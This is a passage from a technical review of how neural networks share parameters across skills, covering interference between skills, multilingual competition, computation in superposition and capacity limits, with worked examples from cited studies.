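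In the Geometry model, one skill can hinder another even when their task vectors are at right angles, because some optimizers make their updates interact. Consider four weights, with (½, ½, ½, ½) as the task vector of a frequent skill and (½, −½, ½, −½) as that of a rare one. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the first step of plain gradient descent is proportional to (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4), which improves both skills. SignGD keeps only the signs, (+, +, +, +), and increases all four weights by the same amount. This step is parallel to the frequent skill's vector, so it leaves the rare skill unchanged.

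The signs change only when the frequent skill's remaining error drops to about 0.11. At that point, its frequency times its error no longer exceeds the rare skill's. From then on, about nine in ten steps go to the rare skill. Learning both skills takes twice as many steps as learning one, however rare the second skill is.

In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, Liu and colleagues found this constant delay with SignGD. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare skill was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, and Adam was in between. The effect also depends on how the task vectors line up with individual weights. SignGD learned four skills at the same pace when each had its own weight, but one after another when the researchers rotated the problem so that every skill used all four weights. The rotation did not change how plain gradient descent behaved.

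Skills can appear one after another without even this kind of interaction. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives each skill its own pair of numbers, whose product is the skill's strength. Growth in either number speeds up growth in the other, so each skill improves slowly at first and then quickly. The skills don't affect each other, but frequent ones emerge earlier because they get more training. With one constant fitted on a single skill, the model predicted fairly well when a two-layer network would learn each of five parity tasks.

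The order in which a language model learns things is weak evidence about overlap. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the loss on an individual token typically stays high, then drops quickly and levels off. The drop comes at different times for different tokens, but at a similar time for the same token across separate training runs. The Domino effect, independent learning at different speeds and skills that build on each other could all produce this pattern, but only overlap predicts that training one skill will make another worse.

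### A dip below chance in language models

Language models sometimes get worse at one task while their overall loss falls. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". They measured how often models from Pythia, an open family with many saved training checkpoints, preferred the correct name to the repeated one over the course of training.

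For the version with 160 million parameters, accuracy started near 50%, fell to 32% by step 2,000 and later rose almost to 100%. The loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip. Nine other training runs of the same size, with different random seeds, data order or initial weights, all dipped below chance.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name to the output. A head that later suppresses this name is still almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". When they transplanted this head's final weights into the early model, the model on average preferred the correct name. In models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the improvement from full training.

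Copying names probably helps with much ordinary text, so in the Geometry model its task vector could have a negative overlap with this skill's. The shape of the curve is consistent with this. But the recovery came from a component that developed later, which a model with fixed task vectors leaves out. The number of parameters also stayed the same during the recovery, so the dip does not show a shortage of dimensions. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first.

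### Opposed gradients in language models

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a language model's loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly slows down. They hypothesize that this happens because of zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves the model's predictions on some tokens makes others worse by nearly the same amount.

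To measure this, they recorded how the loss on each token changed between two checkpoints and calculated

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of their absolute sizes

D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses cancel exactly. If the absolute changes add up to 100 units, a D of 0.5 means gains of 75 units and losses of 25, for a net improvement of 50. A D of 0.95 means gains of 52.5 and losses of 47.5, for a net improvement of only 5.

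That is roughly the change they observed. They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared checkpoints taken each time the number of training steps doubled. Around the slowdown, at about 5,000 steps, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts the improvement in loss tenfold. The average size of the changes also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, but that accounts for only a 1.5-fold reduction.

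Mircea and colleagues also found that the gradients of different tokens increasingly cancelled out. After the slowdown, the gradients predicted the changes in loss well, which supports the view that opposed gradients cause the opposed changes.

After the slowdown, larger models had less cancellation among the changes in loss and kept improving faster. According to the fitted curves, each further doubling of training reduced the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the 472-million-parameter model. The researchers fitted the same type of curve to two existing models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, and found a 3.6% reduction per doubling for OLMo 7B. They could not measure D for the OLMo models because too few early checkpoints were available.

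Larger networks may show this effect because their extra dimensions let them improve more skills at once. Mircea and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Averaged over all parameters, gradient cancellation was stronger in larger models, but these models also had more parameters with little cancellation, and changing those parameters could improve predictions for many tokens together.

However, D depends on the interval between checkpoints. Gains and losses cancelled more completely over shorter intervals. On held-out text, D came close to 1 after a single step, well before the slowdown. D therefore does not directly measure the overlap between task vectors, which would not depend on the interval.

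### Why opposed gradients don't prove a shortage of dimensions

Gradients can oppose each other even if a network has only one skill to learn and more than enough parameters, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose "she ordered a cup of" is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text reveals which. A model can learn everything there is to learn here with one adjustable number that sets the probability of "tea".

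An example that ends in "tea" pushes this number up in proportion to the probability the model gives to "coffee", and an example that ends in "coffee" pushes it down in proportion to the probability of "tea". If the model starts by giving each word 50%, the average upward push is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the average downward push is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which gives D = 0.6. When the model reaches the correct probability of 70% for "tea", the pushes are 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7, so they cancel exactly. D has then risen from 0.6 to 1 simply because the model has learned the right answer.

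The same applies to any model at a minimum of its average loss. The average gradient there is zero, so the gradients of individual examples must cancel unless they are all zero. They could all be zero only if the model fit every example perfectly, which is impossible when the same context has several continuations. Adding parameters does not change this. Fitted laws relating loss to model size usually include a constant that scaling does not remove. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) interpret this constant as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text.

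Liu and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, with extra weight on high-loss tokens. The extra weight sped up training the most when they applied it for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training. They suggest this is because some tokens are noise and keep a high loss whatever the model learns.

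Unpredictable text is unlikely to fully explain zero-sum learning, because the models were not at a minimum when the slowdown began. The loss of the 472-million-parameter model still fell from 3.16 to 2.80 afterwards. Opposition can also change while the number of parameters stays the same. Mircea and colleagues found that, in a 144-million-parameter model, the optimizer AdEMAMix typically led to less cancellation after the slowdown than AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

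A network's starting parameters also matter. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares language models with randomly initialized models as both learn to predict time series, such as sequences of measurements. In the language models, the gradients of different examples pointed in similar directions from the first step. In the randomly initialized models, the average alignment between gradients stayed near zero until sometime between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only then. Prior training on text changes the values of a network's parameters without adding dimensions to the parameter space.

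An experiment would have to separate these causes to provide evidence of a shortage. It could group predictable examples by skill and test, in models of different sizes, whether improving performance on one group worsens performance on another at the end of training. Mircea and colleagues compared individual tokens, each of which may draw on several skills.

### Competition between languages

Languages are a more practical test because researchers can easily count them and add them one at a time. Many studies report a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it trains on more languages. The effect is weaker in larger models, which suggests that languages compete for capacity.

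In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 combinations of model size and number of languages. Some of the models had experts, which are separate blocks of weights, and used only one expert at a time in each layer. They compared the loss on the same 12 languages in models trained on 12 or 200 languages, with the same amount of text per language. Without extra experts, training on 200 languages instead of 12 raised the loss by 0.080 on average. With 32 experts, the increase was 0.014, or 83% less.

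In the largest models of the main experiment, which used about 590 million parameters per token, the additional languages lowered the loss on the original 12 early in training but raised it later. In one comparison, expanding from 50 to 200 languages required 1.92 times as much computation to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those 50 still did worse than before.

Experts add weights, but they also reduce weight sharing between inputs. The result is therefore consistent with either a shortage of dimensions or harmful sharing unrelated to a shortage.

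*ATLAS* quantifies the trade-off for models without experts. Using 774 training runs, Longpre and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss into a term that depends on model size and one that depends on the amount of data. In their formula, if the number of languages doubles while model size and data per language stay the same, the model-size term grows by about 8%, which reflects competition for capacity. The data term shrinks by about 3% because the languages help one another.

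By one estimate, a model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages without loss of quality. That is 32% less text per language. If each language needed its own weights, the model would need four times as many parameters. Most of what it learns must therefore be common to several languages.

### Which languages help each other

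Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. They trained models on an even mixture of two languages and measured how much text these models needed to match a model trained on one of them alone. They measured 80 pairs directly and inferred the rest from other training results. Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, often helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the other languages considered.

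Language pairs with the same writing system averaged −0.23 and pairs with different ones −0.39, where zero means no effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps mainly because the languages then share words and word fragments. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. Pixel language models read text as images and have no list of word fragments. They also got worse at the original languages as training included more languages, but the drop was about as large when the added languages used a familiar script as when they used a new one. A larger model made up for the losses.

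The scores from *ATLAS* also show a limit of the Geometry model. In that model, two equally frequent skills that start at the same level always improve at the same rate, because their overlap is the same in both directions. Training on an even mixture of two languages should therefore help or harm both equally. This is nearly true of French and Spanish, and of Russian and Ukrainian. Across all pairs, however, the benefit of one language to another had a correlation of only −0.11 with the benefit in return. Some of this asymmetry may come from differences in how hard the languages are to learn or in the quality of their text, which the Geometry model does not include.

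The amount of text in each language also matters. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), which covers more than 8,400 small models, reports that adding a billion tokens from similar languages helped languages with little text of their own about as much as 22% more text in the language itself would have. For languages with plenty of text, the addition was as harmful as removing 63% of that text.

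### When adding languages does little harm

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant "curse of multilinguality" in larger models. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rarer languages a larger share, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

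This does not necessarily conflict with the studies that found competition. In the interference equation, a skill's effect is proportional to its frequency. In natural proportions, the 400th most common language makes up a tiny part of the training text, so it can do little harm even if its overlap with English is strongly negative. *ATLAS*, by contrast, used equal amounts of text from each language in its experiments on language coverage. The small rise in English loss when rare languages received more weight also fits the equation.

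Foroutan and colleagues also saw temporary interference when they introduced languages in stages. The loss on earlier languages rose at each transition and then recovered. The order of introduction made little difference to the final result once they accounted for the amount of text in each language.

When skills do compete, the cause is often unclear. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines models that convert informal spellings to standard ones. On average, their performance peaked with two or three languages and declined as more were added, whether the total amount of training text grew or stayed fixed. The paper lists interference, fewer effective parameters per language and less training on each language as possible causes, but notes that the experiment cannot separate them.

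Adding languages does not necessarily cause a shortage of dimensions in activation space. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) considers embeddings that must preserve the relations between concepts within every language and keep translations of a word closer together than words with different meanings. It proves that the number of dimensions this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The construction combines a shared vector for each concept with extra coordinates that identify the language, and about 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof shows that such an arrangement exists, but not how many weights a network needs to compute it or whether training would find it.

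## How a network can use shared weights for one skill at a time

In the Geometry model, every skill interferes with every other, including skills that the current input does not need. Real networks have less interference from unneeded skills because the input helps determine which weights have any effect.

This selection comes from the nonlinear step in each neuron. A common version is the ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. For example, a neuron that adds two yes-or-no inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. If neither is on, a small change to the weights into or out of the neuron doesn't affect the network's answer, so training on that example doesn't change those weights. Two skills can share a layer without interfering with each other if their inputs switch on different neurons. Mixture-of-experts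 models similarly use different blocks of weights for different inputs.

Selection gets harder when there are too few neurons for each skill to have its own.

### Sparse features in a narrow layer

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows how selection works for features. Its input x is a list of features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W compresses the list into a narrower layer, h = Wx, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

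x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b, which are constants added to each output, to make x′ match x as closely as possible. Each feature has a direction Wᵢ in the narrow layer. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

xᵢ|Wᵢ|² + (sum over all other features j of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ) + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is the interference. Inactive features have xⱼ = 0, so they add nothing to it.

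For example, when the model had to store five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have an overlap of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and all vectors have length 1, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the two negative values without changing the correct output. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive ones, but it would also lower the correct output to 0.69. Longer vectors can correct this for only one input value. If an input of 1 gives an output of 1, an input of 0.5 gives about 0.28. The trained models used a slight negative bias.

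This fails when certain pairs of features are active together. If the two features on either side of a third are active, each has an output of 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has an output of 0.62. Such collisions are rare when features are sparse. With five features, each active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3% have two or more. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and found that the terms for zero and one active feature dominate as features become rarer.

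They also trained models with 20 features and five dimensions. When features were always active, the model kept only the five most important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only those five no matter how rare the features were. As features became rarer, the model with the ReLU stored more than five, starting with the less important ones. At first it stored them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, like the two features that share a single number in the example from Shi and colleagues.

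### Storing whole models under different keys

The toy model shares activations between features. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, share the weights themselves. They add the weight matrices of K models, one per task, after multiplying each by the inverse of its own key:

W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹

In the simplest version, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to the layer. Multiplying by the key flips the signs of some weights, and multiplying by it again flips them back. To perform task k, the network applies that task's key to the input x, which gives

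W C_k x = W_k x + ε, where ε = sum over all other tasks s of W_s C_s⁻¹ C_k x

The first term is the output of the model for task k. The error ε comes from the other models, whose signs remain scrambled, so their contributions are negative as often as positive and partly cancel. If the layer has M inputs, the variance of ε relative to the squared signal is roughly proportional to (K − 1)/M. This estimate assumes that the models' weights are about equally large and that the correct weights line up well with the input.

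The formula has the same form as the interference among random task vectors in the Geometry model, (m − 1)/n. The keys turn each model's weights to a nearly orthogonal direction but leave every model active, so all K − 1 other models add noise whether or not they are relevant to the current input. For 50 tasks, √((K − 1)/M) is 0.62 in a layer with 128 inputs and 0.15 in one with 2,048.

Cheung and colleagues tested this by training networks on 50 tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different way. An ordinary network forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones, and after all 50 tasks, its accuracy on the last ten averaged 61.8%. With random sign keys, the average was 97.6%. In the largest network, with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task barely changed after training on the other 49. The keys also help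 during training, because a gradient step for one task reaches the other stored models with scrambled signs.

A layer that connects 2,048 neurons to 2,048 others has more than four million weights, so it has far more dimensions than the experiment's 50 tasks. The experiment shows how a network can avoid interference when it has room, but not how it could hold more tasks than dimensions. The network also needs someone to supply the right key. In a test on slowly rotating images of clothes, Cheung and colleagues gave the network only coarse information about which task was coming. It forgot less than an ordinary network but did worse than with a proper key. A language model has no separate key, so the text has to determine which computation it runs.

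### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Neither method shows that a network can compute new things from compressed information. Elhage and colleagues took a first step by training a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 sparse inputs. An exact solution needs two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, so the network's 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, training produced solutions in which neurons handled several inputs.

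In some of these solutions, the interference was stronger in one direction than the other. For example, a neuron might read input A with weight 2 and input B with weight −½, then write to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron sends the correct value of 1 to A's output but an unwanted 4 to B's. If B is −1, it sends the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. A second neuron pushes B's output below zero when A is active, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. In the Geometry model, two skills always overlap equally in both directions.

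*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a method, with a proof, for computing the AND of every pair of yes-or-no inputs, that is, whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs.

Instead, they connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, one averages all the neurons that connect to both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given input with a probability of 10%. About 100 neurons then connect to both A and B, and their typical average depends on which inputs are on:

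| Inputs that are on | Average over the 100 neurons | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.01 | 0 |

If A and C are on, only the 10% of these neurons that also connect to C become active. A cut-off at 0.5 then gives the right answer. The errors add up as more inputs turn on, so the method works only if few are on at once.

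For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of their number. These growth rates apply to very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 multiplies that by 100, giving about 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, which is more than the number of pairs of inputs. The small example suggests that fewer would be enough in practice.

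Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. A researcher could therefore extract an AND from a network that never learned it and doesn't use it, so being able to read a function from the activations is weak evidence that the network has a skill.

Errors can grow quickly when one such layer feeds another. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert a layer after each computation that pushes values back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network can carry out a long computation with more variables than the network has neurons per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

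### Packing many small networks into a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) replaces the AND gates with small neural networks, each of which can perform any task. This is closer to superposition of skills, because the large network's weights are a sum of parts that each implement one small network.

Suppose there are T small networks with d neurons per layer, and the large network has D neurons per layer, fewer than the Td that they would need separately. The construction copies each small neuron onto several large ones, and each large neuron serves many small networks. Averaging over the copies keeps the damage small when two active networks clash on a single neuron. Four assumptions make this work:

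- Only a few small networks, z of them, are active on any input.
- All the neurons of an idle small network are at 0.
- An idle small network ignores small disturbances and does not amplify them.
- The weights of different small networks are unrelated.

Bushnaq and Mendel later noted that some of their mathematics was wrong, though they say this changes the main conclusions little. The noise in the original construction grew too fast from layer to layer. In the corrected version, active networks first leak into idle ones through the neurons they share. This leak is about √(zd/D) in size and does little harm in the first layer.

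An idle small network has zero activations, but its weights are still present, and from the second layer on they turn the leak into noise that reaches the active networks. If every neuron let this noise through, it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. That factor is greater than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, so the noise would grow exponentially with depth.

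The ReLU prevents this as long as the leak is small. Neurons that serve only idle networks stay at 0, and noise can pass only through the few neurons that active networks use. In layer l, the noise on an active network is then about

√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

The noise still accumulates, but only with the square root of the depth. For the error to stay small on every small network and every permitted input, the number of small networks can be at most about

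T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of a small one has d², so even with a single active network the capacity is about one small network for each set of weights it would need on its own. The gain is in neurons. Without sharing, only D/d small networks would fit.

A network with 1,000 neurons per layer could fit only 250 small networks of width 4 without sharing, while the formula gives a ceiling of 62,500. At that ceiling, the noise would be as large as the signal by the second layer. With 557 small networks and one active, the estimated noise is about 0.09 in the second layer and 0.21 in the sixth. In a hand-built network of this size, most of the 557 worked for two or three layers. After that, the noise began to switch on neurons that should have stayed at 0. This let through more noise, and the errors grew faster than the formula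 predicts.

Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that "there is no superposition in parameter space", meaning that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. The small networks in their construction share weights, so their directions in parameter space can overlap, but there are no more directions than dimensions.

The Geometry model has a similar limit, even though Liu and colleagues describe models with more tasks than parameter dimensions. For random, equally frequent tasks, its best expected loss is 1 − n/m, which amounts to a total improvement of n over all m tasks. The network could achieve the same improvement by learning n tasks perfectly and ignoring the rest.

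### Why parameters set the limit

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit that holds for any arrangement of the weights. They consider a network with a fixed architecture that must be able to compute every function in some family, given suitable parameters. In one such family, each function computes m pairwise ANDs and outputs the results in a specified order, which can be any order.

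The proof works by counting these functions. There are m! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which grows in proportion to m log m. A million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits. The requirement is still of order m log m if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. In this case, Adler and Shavit use test inputs that each switch on one of the required pairs, because otherwise a network that always output "no" would be right most of the time.

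The paper's abstract states the lower bound in parameters, but the theorem states it in bits. The two are equivalent only if each parameter holds a constant number of bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a million ANDs would need at least 1.2 million parameters, or slightly more than one per AND. If parameters could have unlimited precision, a lower bound on bits would not imply a minimum number of parameters.

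The limit on neurons also depends on the network having a fixed number of layers, each with n × n weights. With constant precision, n must be at least of order √(m log m). In the example, a single square layer with 1.2 million weights would have about 1,100 neurons. Merely representing a million features takes far fewer neurons, because the number required grows only with log m. A layer of n neurons can represent exponentially many features in n, but the network can compute at most about n²/log n of them.

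Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, using on the order of √m log m neurons and making no errors. For most inputs, the method gives each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs there. A bias then removes the signal unless both have arrived. Later layers clean up the remaining noise, so the network can perform many such computations in sequence. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the required network size by about v·2^v log m, and v·2^v is 10,240 for ten active inputs.

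Part of the limit comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. If the outputs can come in any order and the network can make some errors, the proven minimum number of bits grows in proportion to m instead of m log m, provided that the network computes no more than half of all possible pairs.

The limit also applies only to families of functions. A single function can need far fewer weights. For example, a layer constructed by Hänni and colleagues computes the AND of every pair of inputs. When the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, so the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of inputs, so with enough inputs the layer computes more ANDs than it has weights. This is possible because all the ANDs follow one rule, so the network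 doesn't have to store a choice between functions. Any later layer that uses a particular AND still needs weights to pick it out.

Similarly, with the hundred task vectors arranged like the ribs of an umbrella, three weights are enough to bring all hundred skills to their target, but not to set each skill's level independently. A network can thus compute far more skills than it has neurons. It can also compute more skills than it has parameters if the skills have enough in common, but not if it must be able to learn any combination of them, at least at fixed precision.

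These theorems do not directly set a limit for a language model, because a trained model is one function. Adler and Shavit sketch a possible extension, which assumes without proof that training the same architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text always produces clearly different models. If so, the architecture's parameters would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words.

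### Evidence from small trained networks

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Much of the debate about whether it does concerns one small network, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test their method of decomposing weights. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the rest gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

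Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The original network carried its inputs past the neurons through a random embedding, which mixed a little of each input into the outputs for the others. To correct for this, the neurons had to learn ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed mixing matrix, instead of ReLU(x) alone. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and disappeared when they set M to zero. A network already trained with mixing fell back to the simple solution when they continued training it without mixing. They could not fully explain how the network uses M, but their tests show that the network's low loss was not evidence that it computed 100 functions.

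In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers. With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily relative to small ones. An error of 1 on a single output adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 on 100 outputs under squared error, or on 10,000 outputs under the fourth power. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 had a similar effect.

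In the network trained on the fourth power, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. To test whether the set identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another's set of neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the second input's. The simple solution's loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. This is good evidence that training can find shared computation, although the outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1 according to Shi and colleagues.

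Training can also find a solution that differs from the theory. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, with three inputs active at a time. The construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to only a few inputs, but in the trained networks each neuron was connected to all of them, and each connection had one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25.

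For any two inputs, each neuron gives both inputs the high weight, both the low weight, or one of each. Adding the outputs of the neurons that weight the two inputs equally and subtracting the outputs of those that weight them differently gives the AND of the inputs. Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

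These networks had few neurons but many weights. The readout layer had 10 million weights, about 2,000 for each pair. Newgas's result therefore shows that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons, but doesn't test whether it can compute more functions than it has parameters.

Adler and Shavit's method uses a set of neurons for each output. They report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found this method in small networks after ordinary training. The solution a network learns evidently depends on the task and the loss. The networks of Newgas and of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also have only one layer of ReLU neurons. In packed networks, the most serious noise appears from the second layer on, so these one-layer networks did not have to learn how to stop errors from accumulating.

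For large language models, the evidence is indirect. If a network corrects errors, small disturbances to its activations should barely affect its output until they are large enough, when the output should change more sharply. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel that found this pattern in GPT-2 small, and call it weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that also disturbed activations and found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

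## Whether today's language models have fewer dimensions than skills

Liu and colleagues conjecture that today's language models are under-parameterised, with more tasks than parameter dimensions, but they do not measure this. They explain the conjecture as meaning that the models "cannot overfit to all language data", which is a different sense of "under-parameterised", having too few parameters to fit the training data. Their main argument is that the case for building ever larger models rests on the assumption that billions of parameters are still too few for the complexity of language.

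A model can have too few parameters to fit its data exactly without having fewer dimensions than skills. Suppose a network trains on sums of two ten-digit numbers, and each example ends with a random digit that the network also has to predict. An exact fit would require memorizing every random digit, so a large enough dataset would exceed the memory of any network. But the only skill the network has to learn is addition.

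In simulations of the Geometry model, the loss drops suddenly when the number of dimensions gets close enough to the number of tasks. Liu and colleagues do not expect such a drop at current language model sizes, so its absence is weak evidence about whether today's models have fewer dimensions than skills.

### How many skills arithmetic contains

Nobody has counted a language model's skills, and the count depends on how finely you divide them. Arithmetic could be one skill, or four, with one for each basic operation. If every sum is a separate skill, there are 10,000 skills for adding two numbers from 0 to 99, and a million for adding two numbers from 0 to 999.

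The Geometry model suggests counting two examples as the same skill if training on them moves the weights in the same direction. A network that memorizes sums has a separate direction for each one. In a network that has learned to carry digits, training on 27 + 48 should also improve 36 + 59, so the two sums would count as one skill. The number of arithmetic skills therefore depends on how the network does the sums, and it can fall during training if the network replaces memorized answers with a method.

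The gradients for two examples are rarely exactly parallel or at right angles, so anyone who groups predictions by their gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did, has to decide how finely to split the groups.

Counting only linearly independent directions would avoid having to choose how to divide skills, but it could never reveal a shortage of dimensions, because there cannot be more of these directions than dimensions. If every training example counts as a skill, any model trained on more examples than it has parameters has a shortage by definition. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the conjecture is informative only if some intermediate way of dividing skills yields more than 8 billion of them.

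A model can also run out of room long before its skills outnumber its dimensions. If every skill took up 1,000 parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters would be full after 8 million skills. Evidence that a model has run out of room therefore doesn't by itself show that it has fewer dimensions than skills.

### Lower loss in larger models

Larger models reach a lower loss if they have enough data. A shortage of dimensions would explain this, because each added dimension would let the model learn more skills.

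But error can also keep falling as a network grows when the network has only one skill to learn. Suppose a network has to output the square of a number between 0 and 1. With one layer of ReLU neurons, its output is a curve made of straight pieces, and each extra piece takes roughly one more neuron. If k equally wide pieces join points on the true curve, the largest error is 1/(4k²), which is 0.0025 for ten pieces and about 0.0006 for twenty.

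### Tokens per parameter

Many recent open models are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its 2025 technical report. That is about 4,400 tokens per parameter for the 8.2-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

The ratio is much lower for some large models. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 15 tokens per parameter, or 480 if we count only the 32 billion parameters it uses for each token.

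These ratios partly reflect costs. DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers of frontier models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run after training. A high ratio is also weak evidence about the number of skills, since trillions of tokens can contain the same skill many times.

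### Bits stored per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to measure how much a model can store. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-2, from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704 bits.

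Random sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If a model assigns a sequence probability p, a compression program can use the model to store it in about −log₂ p bits. Without the model, the sequence takes 704 bits, and the difference is the amount the model has memorized.

As the dataset grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, as much information as 36,000 of the sequences. The result is a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights.

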